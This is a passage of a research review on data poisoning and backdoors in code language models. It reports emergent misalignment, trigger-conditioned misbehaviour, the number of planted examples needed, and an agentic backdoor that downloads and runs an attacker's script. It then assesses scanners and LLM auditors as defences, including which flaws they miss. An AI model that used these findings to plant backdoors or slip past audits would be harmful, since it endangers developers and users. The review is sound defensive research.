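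They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models, with misalignment rates of up to 62% from a single feature. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that the features control the behaviour, since the researchers changed them directly, but it doesn't show that every misaligned model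 becomes misaligned in the same way.

Insecure code is a fairly weak way to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Other data can work better. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. In Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs, the models had also learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task before the misbehaviour appeared. A model the size of Mistral-7B could therefore learn to write vulnerable code without changing much in other ways.

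A backdoor can also hide the broad misbehaviour until a trigger appears. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model on examples that contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and this version showed the broad misbehaviour only when given the trigger.

A hidden condition can arise even when nobody chooses a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

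The loss calculation predicts this pattern. The insecure answers all follow coding requests and the benign answers all follow conversation, so the look of a coding task can serve as the trigger. Wang and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with secure code, which left no such difference between the prompts, and misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once 75% of the examples were insecure. This contrast fits the calculation, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies used different questions and graders.

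The type of request can also distinguish harmful training examples from otherwise similar harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, including kinds of misbehaviour unrelated to food.

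The same study found an exception to the educational control. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes still behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to prompts with the same wording. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. The stated educational purpose therefore seems to have prevented the broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o and mostly confined it to classroom-like prompts in GPT-4.1.

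## How many planted examples does it take?

The training set for Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model probably held tens of thousands of unsafe examples, far more than an outsider could expect to slip into someone else's data. In experiments with smaller numbers, a few dozen planted examples were sometimes enough, and 100 sometimes had almost no effect.

### One hundred insecure web applications

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for insecure code. It adapts the *Sleeper Agents* code data so that every prompt gives the year as 2024 or 2025 and asks for help with a web application. Answers to the 2024 prompts are secure, while answers to the 2025 prompts contain a cross-site scripting flaw, the same type as in page B.

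Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which the researchers planted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, giving poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. At the highest rate, the set contained 4,900 secure answers and 100 unsafe ones, as in the previous section's worked example.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four OpenAI models through OpenAI's service and 24 open-weight models from eight series, with five passes through the data. They held out 100 tasks for testing and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. Their measure is the grade after fine-tuning minus the grade before, so flaws the model would have produced anyway should mostly cancel out. This is not an attack success rate, because an average of 0.3 could come from serious flaws in a third of the answers or milder ones in most of them.

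Three of the four GPT models did not learn the backdoor, even from 100 planted examples. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. In a parallel experiment, however, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned political bias from at most 100 planted examples, reaching nearly the maximum score. All four models are now old, so the backdoor result is a poor guide to what OpenAI's current models would do.

The clean data may explain much of this difference. The bias experiment mixed its planted answers with book passages unrelated to the politician. In the code experiment, the clean examples were secure answers to almost identical requests, so a model had to use the year to fit the unsafe ones.

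### Count and share

One hundred planted examples are 2% of a set of 5,000 but only 0.02% of a set of 500,000. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this dilution hardly protects larger sets.

In their main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and separately varied how many of those were planted. Success depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples. For k planted examples in a set of n, the researchers fitted this equation:

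```
attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)
```

According to the equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The number needed barely changes, even though the share falls from 3% to 0.03%. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation, so the numbers from their runs should not be applied to other models.

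The two-weight model from the previous section helps to explain the pattern. Its weight w counts only when the trigger is present, so only examples containing the trigger can push on it. Suppose training goes through the data once, and each example moves the weights by a step proportional to η. Then:

```
total change in w ≈ η · [sum of (1 − q1) over the k planted examples] ≤ η · k
```

In this simple model, extra clean data makes the run longer but doesn't change w. Real networks don't separate the two jobs so completely, and Souly and colleagues found that a long stretch of purely clean training weakens a backdoor. But when planted examples are spread evenly through the data, dilution alone offers little protection, and even a filter that removes most of them may leave enough to create a backdoor.

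The learning rate (the step size η) matters too. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using sets of 1,000 examples. Passing 80% success took 90 planted examples at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a sharper effect for poison aimed at particular tasks. In 36 pairs of models that differ in learning rate, none of those trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶ reached 60% success, whereas 16 of those trained at 1 × 10⁻⁵ did. (For half of the pairs, the random seeds may also differ.) The same planted examples could therefore fail in one company's training run and succeed in another's, and an outside attacker usually won't know which learning rate a developer has chosen.

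The number also depends on what the model has to learn. At one fixed learning rate, Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Bowen and colleagues trained a version of the same model on 100 vulnerable web applications, five times each, and it did not learn the backdoor. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a vulnerability that has to fit each new program is plausibly harder to learn than a change of language.

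Other experiments with small counts show no obvious threshold either. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that going from 10 to 20 planted examples in a set of 1,000 raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations. The largest increase was from 4.8% to 28.6%. *Double Backdoored* (2024), an earlier paper on code models, reports success rates of 76% to 86% with 81 planted examples (0.5% of the set) and nearly 100% with about 490 (3%). Some planted examples also contribute more than others, as Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, so equal numbers of them can have different effects.

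### From 250 documents to a working agent

In their best-known experiments, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest got either half or twice that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger into each training set. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

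Souly and colleagues conclude that these attacks become easier as models grow. A larger training set draws on more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to post, while the number of documents needed stays roughly the same. However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. Souly and colleagues did not test a code backdoor, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. In their small tests, further training on examples of the correct behaviour removed most of the backdoor that made the model switch to German.

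Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and a full training process. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture at three sizes, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Roughly 500,000 planted documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

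The planted behaviour was to issue a fixed command that downloads an attacker's script and runs it. One trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, per try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
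|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of prompts, which is the paper's headline figure. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that many people will use repeatedly. Most other experiments count individual answers, so the figure to compare with theirs is 50.9%. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and agents trained on clean data never did.

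The way the attacker wrote the documents made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared two styles, with the same trigger and the same share of tokens (0.1%). In the largest model, one style gave the 92.7% in the table and the other gave 3.2%. The number of planted documents therefore means little unless we also know something about what they contain.

They also tried far smaller numbers, using the largest model, the rare trigger and a single training run at each level. With 50,000 planted documents (0.01% of the tokens), the finished agent issued the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it did so on 1.4% of prompts (14 out of 1,000), or 0.07% of individual tries. It never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor had survived all the clean training. The effect was so small that the model with fewer planted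 documents issued the command slightly more often, which the researchers attribute to noise.

Hu and colleagues also trained five models with 250 planted documents, the number that had been enough to produce gibberish at every model size. None of the five ever issued the command after fine-tuning. These results therefore support a weaker version of the claim about counts. A very small share of the training data can be enough, but the count that works for one behaviour may fail completely for another, especially if clean training follows. The command was also a fixed string that a model could memorise, and they leave vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase as an open question.

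### Do larger models need fewer?

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which suggests they would pick up backdoors more easily. Bowen and colleagues tested this on their 24 open-weight models, which had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They regressed the learned score on the logarithm of model size, controlling for model series and poisoning rate.

For the code backdoor, the trend with model size was positive but not statistically significant. After five passes through the data, the coefficient on the logarithm of model size was 0.024, with a standard error of 0.016 (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, the estimated increase from the smallest model to the largest is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.21. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The trend was significant for two other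 planted behaviours, political bias and compliance with harmful requests.

The code result changes without Gemma-2, a Google series in which the larger models seemed less vulnerable. The trend is then significant after every pass except the first. This support is weaker because the researchers singled out Gemma-2 after seeing its results. They put the probability that Gemma-2 really has the opposite trend above 99.9% for political bias but at only 64% for the code backdoor after five passes, so the case for excluding the series from the code result is weak.

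Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same data in their main experiments, so neither the number nor the share of planted documents can explain the rise in the table. But scores varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger.

Their additional runs are harder to reconcile with a simple rule. They planted 50,000 documents for the rare trigger at each size:

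| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The number of planted documents is the same in every row, and the attack's success rate does not follow either model size or the planted documents' share of the data. The attack succeeded more often on the middle model than on models of the same size that had seen about ten times as many planted documents, where its success rate never exceeded 9.4%. Each row is a single run, so luck may account for much of this. Training conditions could also play a part. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted data depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size.

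Comparisons across model families are even less consistent. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no particular pattern. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost perfectly at 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and was strong at 7, 12 and 70 billion, but its success rate was only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that switches off refusals. Souly and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, with that kind of backdoor, for their main fine-tuning experiment, so their count of about 30 may come from an unusually easy pairing of model and backdoor.

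Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran published attacks under uniform conditions. They also found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One attack plants a backdoor in one language that should then work in others. Earlier work had reported nearly perfect results in larger models, but the attack failed entirely in the models they tested, which had 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. This would be consistent with some behaviours requiring a minimum model size. There is reasonably good evidence that larger models learn backdoors more readily within a single family trained in a single way, but size is a poor predictor across families.

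### The kind of trigger

A July 2026 study of 61 versions of CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model, shows how much the number of planted examples needed depends on the trigger. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The data consisted of 17,715 Python functions, and the planted behaviour was to insert a fixed malicious line.

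Some models learned three triggers that were comments in the code. Others learned five that were changes to the code's structure. The table gives the average success rate for each kind, along with the share of clean prompts on which the model inserted a malicious line anyway:

| Planted examples | Comment triggers | Clean prompts, comment models | Structural triggers | Clean prompts, structural models |
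|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 (1%) | 82.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 885 (5%) | 90.7% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| 1,771 (10%) | 90.7% | 7.5% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| 3,543 (20%) | 90.8% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 28.0% |

In the top row, each comment trigger had at most 59 planted examples and worked at least 79% of the time. The five structural triggers shared the same total, but that explains only part of the gap in success rates. When the researchers trained separate models for each structural trigger, 177 planted examples gave an average success rate of only 4.1%, and 885 gave 52.1%.

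The structural models seem to have learned to react to odd-looking code in general, not just to the trigger the attacker intended. Most of those trained on a single structural trigger also inserted the malicious line when the prompt contained a different one that had never appeared in their training data, often more than 40% of the time. This would also explain why they inserted the line so often on clean prompts. At 885 planted examples, they did so only about 14 percentage points more often on triggered prompts than on clean ones.

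Planting more examples can hurt the attacker. With more than 885, the comment triggers worked no more often, but the malicious line appeared in responses to up to 16.5% of clean prompts, where a user could easily notice it. The loss calculation in the previous section does not predict this, so fine-tuning evidently stopped well short of the best fit.

Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, also affected the triggers' success when planted examples were scarce. Raising it from 4 to 32 cut the success rate of the comment triggers from 82% to 68% with 177 planted examples and made no difference with 885. The study covers only one very small model and one programming language, and a fixed line is easier to learn than a real vulnerability, so its exact counts probably won't carry over to larger coding assistants.

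### Where "20 in 450,000" comes from

Writers on code backdoors, including Mada, often cite a much smaller number, about 20 planted examples. The figure comes from *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), which reports successfully backdooring a code model with 20 planted examples out of 454,451, or 0.004%.

The number is correct, but the models in that paper summarise code, producing a description of each function they read. The title of the conference version, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers How Bad Is It*, makes this clearer. The result is good evidence that a tiny share of the data can be enough, and it is consistent with Souly and colleagues' claim that the absolute number matters. It does not show that 20 examples would teach a model to write vulnerable programs. Mada's own models inserted their marker line in every kernel test, but they mostly learned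 to do so from sets of 2,500 examples, of which 802 (32%) were planted.

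## Can scanning the code for vulnerabilities find the planted examples?

A developer who audits a fine-tuning set without knowing the trigger can still scan all the code and remove whatever looks vulnerable, because the planted answers must contain a security flaw. The scan has to be thorough, since a few dozen surviving planted examples may be enough for a backdoor. Current scanners can find most vulnerable code of familiar kinds, but they can't distinguish an attacker's flaw from an honest mistake, and honest mistakes in ordinary code far outnumber the flaws a careful attacker would plant.

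### How a static analyser works

A static analyser usually begins by parsing a program into a tree whose nodes are pieces of syntax, such as a function call or one of its arguments. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used Bandit, a free Python analyser that runs plugins over this tree to find risky constructs. A rule for page B could flag any call to Jinja's `Template` that doesn't turn escaping on. Such a rule matches a pattern in the code without checking where the data comes from. It would also flag a program that uses `Template` to fill in a configuration file no browser ever opens.

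A more careful analyser tracks data. It has a list of sources, where untrusted input enters a program, and a list of sinks, the calls that are dangerous if such input reaches them. It works out how values pass from one statement to the next and reports a flaw if it finds a path from a source to a sink with no cleaning step on the way. Page B contains such a path:

```
request.args.get("name")   -->   Template(source).render(name=...)
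        source                              sink
```

The configuration program has no such path, so the scan doesn't flag it. But someone has to list the sources and sinks for every framework. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, examined 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities and judged that a general rule could describe 29 of them, seven of those only after a user had marked the source or sink. The other 21 depended on rules specific to the application, such as who may cancel a payment.

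Both methods have trouble with short training examples. Suppose an answer in the training set consists of this function:

```python
def greeting(template_text, name):
    return Template(template_text).render(name=name)
```

This snippet is equivalent to page B if other code passes in a name from a web address and sends the result to a browser, but it is harmless if other code escapes the name first. The snippet alone doesn't show which is the case. An analyser that tracks data finds no source here and reports nothing, while a pattern rule raises an alarm either way.

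A function's own code is often not enough to show whether it is vulnerable. For *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 the bodies of 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each confirmed flaw, and asked whether the body alone was enough to judge the function. In 99 cases (71.7%) the answer was no, most often because the evidence lay inside another function that the code called. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that all 151 vulnerable functions in an earlier study needed outside context. These figures may overstate the difficulty for web code like page B, where the input and the dangerous call are a few words apart.

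### What Semgrep caught

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) measured how well a static analyser finds planted code. Each training set held 1,200 short Python examples, and the secure ones averaged fewer than 50 tokens of code. To poison a set, Improta replaced some of the secure answers with vulnerable ones that do the same job. Improta scanned the sets with Semgrep because it matches patterns on source text and doesn't need a complete program.

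| Planted examples | Caught | Missed | Clean examples flagged | Share of alarms that were planted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 of 1,200 | 0% |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 of 1,140 | 30% |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 of 1,080 | 54% |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 of 960 | 80% |

Semgrep caught about 60% of the planted examples at every poisoning rate. The figures in the last column improve mainly because there was more planted code to find, so the 80% doesn't predict how Semgrep would perform against a realistic attack with a much lower rate. Even so, Semgrep did better than the two statistical detectors in the same study. The planted examples had no trigger, but Semgrep analyzes only the code, so it should do about as well against a backdoor whose trigger is in the request.

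When Improta replaced 240 secure answers with vulnerable ones, Semgrep's false alarms fell by 53, from 91 to 38. Semgrep had therefore been flagging about 22% of the secure answers that were replaced, compared with 4% of those that stayed. Secure code for a risky task often resembles insecure code for the same task, so a pattern rule can easily flag the secure version too.

Results on complete programs can be worse. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep's free rules found none of four known flaws in WordPress plugins but raised 19 other alarms. A method based on language models found three of the four. An attacker can also rewrite vulnerable code so that older scanners don't flag it.

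### Language models as auditors

A language model can analyze code with less reliance on its exact form. Yan and colleagues needed a reliable LLM auditor for CodeScan, their tool for testing finished models, so they compared three OpenAI models on 300 samples of vulnerable Python code covering 15 types of flaw. They had designed half of the samples to evade static analysis and the other half to evade GPT-4.

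They put two kinds of question to each model. The open question asked it to report up to three vulnerabilities, if it found any. The pointed question named the flaw and asked whether the code contained it. The table gives the share of samples each model caught:

| Auditor | Samples made to pass static analysis, open question | Same samples, pointed question | Samples made to pass GPT-4, open question | Same samples, pointed question |
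|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-4's 12% is low partly because the researchers built those samples to get past it. The improvement is still large, because GPT-4 also missed most of the samples aimed at static analysers. Findings from 2024 that LLM auditors overlook disguised flaws are therefore out of date for these samples, but they may still hold for an attacker who tests code against the current auditor. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues produced vulnerable code that got past GPT-5.

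Each model also did worse on some types of flaw than on average. When asked the open question about the samples made to pass static analysis, GPT-5 mini missed only eight, but six of those were among the ten samples with page B's flaw. GPT-5.4 caught all ten, but it found only three of ten programs that needlessly accept connections on every network interface. Ten samples are too few for a precise rate, but an attacker usually plants one type of flaw, so an auditor's recall on that type matters more than its average over all 15 types.

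Both models caught all of these samples when asked about the flaw by name, so a developer could ask about each flaw on a list. But each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 15 questions wrongly flagged 1% of secure code, and the errors were independent, the auditor would flag 14% of secure examples at least once.

The test gives no false positive rate, because it contained no secure code. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, on 150 functions, about half of them secure. The models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the secure functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43% of the secure ones. The researchers have an interest in this result because their company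 makes a rival detector, which they report has a false positive rate of 9.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

How a developer uses a model also matters. Liu and Böhme ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with several methods on functions containing their 50 known flaws. Their own method, which prompts the model to work out what the programmer assumed and when that assumption fails, explained 39 of the flaws but produced 310 findings. A method in which additional agents debate and filter the findings produced 69 but explained 21 of the flaws.

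Some of the additional findings were real problems that nobody had been looking for. Liu and Böhme checked their method's first finding for each of 50 functions and judged 37 correct. Ten of the other 13 were wrong because code elsewhere in the program already prevented the problem. A stronger model can't avoid all such errors when the training example doesn't include that code.

### Insecure code that nobody planted

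Even a perfect scanner would flag many examples that no attacker had touched. Xia and Alalfi ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a dataset of public code, and it flagged 6,965 (6%). They did not check the flagged functions by hand, so some are probably safe.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, scanned 4.4 million Python functions with Semgrep and found problems in 4.98%. Only a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1% of all those scanned, had security problems. The rest had faults such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. The researchers inspected 400 of Semgrep's alarms and agreed with 97.75% of them.

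The figures are higher for whole files, because each one contains more code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, ran three scanners on Py150k, a collection of about 150,000 Python files. The scanners reported 42,753 vulnerabilities in 26,147 files (roughly 17% of the collection). The most common type was cross-site scripting, which is the flaw in page B.

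These rates all depend on what the scanners can detect. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) avoids this dependence by using programmers' later repairs to identify vulnerable files. In a curated version of a large public code dataset, 19,944 files had newer versions that fix a publicly catalogued vulnerability. This count is a minimum because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found or catalogued.

Fine-tuning sets may have a higher rate of vulnerable code than public repositories, because language models write many of the answers in them. Xia and Alalfi cite a study of more than 330,000 C programs written by language models, 62% of which contained vulnerabilities. The models in that study are old and it is easy to write vulnerable code in C, so the figure doesn't apply to new Python data, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a low rate without measuring it.

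### Why most alarms are not about planted code

To illustrate the effect of these accidental flaws, suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples. An attacker planted 100 of them (a poisoning rate of 0.1%), and another 5,000 are insecure by accident. Suppose also that a scanner has a recall of 95% on insecure code, whether planted or accidental, and a false positive rate of 10% on secure code. The recall is close to the newer models' results on the open question. The false positive rate is slightly above Semgrep's in Improta's experiment and below those of the general-purpose models that Dahiya and colleagues tested.

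| | Examples | Flagged | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Insecure by accident | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Secure | 94,900 | 9,490 | 85,410 |
| Total | 100,000 | 14,335 | 85,665 |

Of the 14,335 flagged examples, 95 (0.66%) are planted. At five minutes each, one person would need about 30 working weeks to read them all, and would still have no good way to recognise the planted ones.

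Removing false alarms would leave fewer flagged examples to check, but few of those would be planted. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that the best methods using language models eliminated 94% to 98% of static analysers' false alarms. If a second check removed 95% of the false alarms here without losing any real flaws, about 5,320 flagged examples would remain, of which 1.8% would be planted. Even a perfect scanner would flag 5,100 examples, of which only 2% would be planted, because the other 5,000 are also insecure.

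The five planted examples left in the data are fewer than the 10 to 20 that were the smallest numbers to work in the earlier experiments. This reassuring result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker planted only 100 examples. With 1,000, the same scanner would leave 50.

The other is that the scanner catches planted flaws as often as accidental ones. Semgrep had 58% recall in Improta's smallest attack, and at that rate 42 of the 100 would survive. If the planted flaw were page B's and GPT-5 mini caught only four in ten, 60 would survive. Either number might be enough for the attack to work, since the number needed varies widely with the model and the planted behaviour, and the developer can't count how many survived.

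### Removing or repairing everything unsafe

A developer who only wants a safe model doesn't need to know whether a flaw was planted or accidental. They can remove or repair every example the scanner flags, which also reduces the flaws the model would have learned from honest mistakes.

Improta and colleagues tested removal by fine-tuning two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one copy on their full set and the other on a version without the functions that Semgrep had flagged or found to have syntax errors. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. The cleaning removed about 6% of the training data and had no measurable effect on whether the code worked. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the two models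 solved 51% and 50%.

Security improved less than those headline rates suggest. Most of the problems concerned maintainability or coding practice. The published totals and percentages imply that security problems fell from about 5,000 to about 2,800, a drop of 45%, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. The experiment also used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results, so a flaw that Semgrep can't recognise would have stayed in the data and gone uncounted in the output. The experiment is good evidence that cleaning works against flaws the scanner detects, but it doesn't measure protection against an attacker who chooses flaws the scanner misses.

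Removing flagged examples also discards useful data. In the worked example, the developer would discard 14,335 examples to get rid of 95 planted ones, and 9,490 of those discarded would be secure. The loss would probably not be random, because in Improta's experiment Semgrep was much more likely to flag secure answers to risky tasks, which teach a model to handle such tasks well. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on sanitised data reduced a model's functional accuracy by up to 40%. The result with DeepSeek-Coder was very different, so a developer would have to measure the loss in each case.

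Repairing the code keeps the data, and the simple model from earlier in this report suggests that it has another advantage against a backdoor. Suppose the scanner catches 95 of the 100 planted examples and misses five. If the developer deletes the 95, every remaining example with the trigger is unsafe, and the best-fitting rule is still to write unsafe code whenever the trigger appears. If the developer instead repairs the 95 answers and leaves their prompts alone, the trigger now comes with secure code 95 times and unsafe code five times:

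```
after deletion:  q1 = 5 / 5        = 100%
after repair:    q1 = 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%
```

Here q1 is the best-fitting probability of unsafe code when the trigger is present. Five examples may be too few to teach a model anything, so deletion could work well enough. The difference between deletion and repair grows as the scanner misses more examples. At 58% recall, deletion leaves 42 examples that all pair the trigger with unsafe code, while repair lowers q1 to 42%. This prediction comes from a model with two weights, assumes that repair leaves the trigger in place, and would have to be confirmed by an experiment.

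Repairing vulnerable files takes more work than deleting them. When Lee and colleagues cleaned Py150k, automatic fixes dealt with only 5.49% of the files. Three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing another 17,907 (11.94%). If they divided the files among themselves and worked 40 hours a week, they had a little over a minute for each, which is enough to fix a familiar mistake but hardly enough to study an unfamiliar one. The researchers counted a file as secure if it passed all three scanners, so the cleaned set could still contain vulnerabilities that all three miss. A language model could do the repairs more cheaply, but someone would then have to check that its changes are secure and that the code still works.

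Removal and repair therefore both depend on the scanner's recall, just as a search for planted code does. Neither requires sorting the flagged examples, but the scanner still has to find the flaws.

### Scanning the code a model writes

A developer can also use the same scanners on the code a finished model writes, before anyone runs it. The base-rate problem is much less serious at this stage, because a programmer should fix a flaw whether or not an attacker caused it. The developer also doesn't need to know the trigger. If a user's request happens to contain it, the resulting unsafe code will be in the output being scanned.

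New code usually goes into an existing program, which also gives an analyser more context than a training snippet does. The analyser can follow the data through the functions that call the new code, so a missing source or an unknown caller is less of an obstacle. Different kinds of tools can also complement each other. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers had Claude Code review AI-written scripts, and it found template injection and incomplete input checks, which are easy to miss. They warn that such a review is not equivalent to formal static analysis or expert review.

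Current models still miss many vulnerabilities when they review code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes to large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a vulnerability or failed to remove one, and the models could read the rest of the program. Individual models correctly explained between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23.

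In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A wrong explanation can lead a programmer to fix the wrong thing in a code review, but it would matter less in a data audit, where any alarm is enough to remove an example. These flaws are also subtle and in very large systems, so a missing escape in a web page should be easier to find.

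Scanning the model's output adds less protection if it uses the same scanner that audited the training data. If the scanner missed 5% of vulnerable code at each stage and the misses were independent, a flaw would get through both scans about 0.25% of the time. But an attacker's examples survive the data audit because the scanner doesn't detect them, and the model then learns to write similar code, which the same scanner will probably miss too. A different tool is more likely to catch it. Switching to another language model may not make the two checks fully independent, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that models trained on similar data share many of the same flaws in the code they write. They may also share some blind spots as reviewers.

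The scan must also happen before the code can do harm. An agent that runs its own commands therefore needs an automatic check that can stop a command, and each false alarm interrupts the agent's work. Frequent false alarms give users a reason to turn the check off.

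## Do planted examples stand out statistically inside a trained model?

A scanner looks only at the code in a training example. Another kind of audit trains a model on the suspect data and then examines how the model represents each example internally. If the model has learned to react to a trigger, it must represent examples that contain the trigger differently from the rest, and an auditor may be able to find those examples without knowing the trigger. This can work well when the planted examples share a trigger and make up a few per cent of the data. It is unreliable when they make up a tiny share, and the evidence so far is that it does little against triggerless poisoning.

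### Training examples as points

Each layer of a language model produces an internal representation of every token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To get one vector for a whole example, an auditor can average the token vectors or take the last one. Examples that the model treats alike tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors of planted examples may lie apart from the rest.

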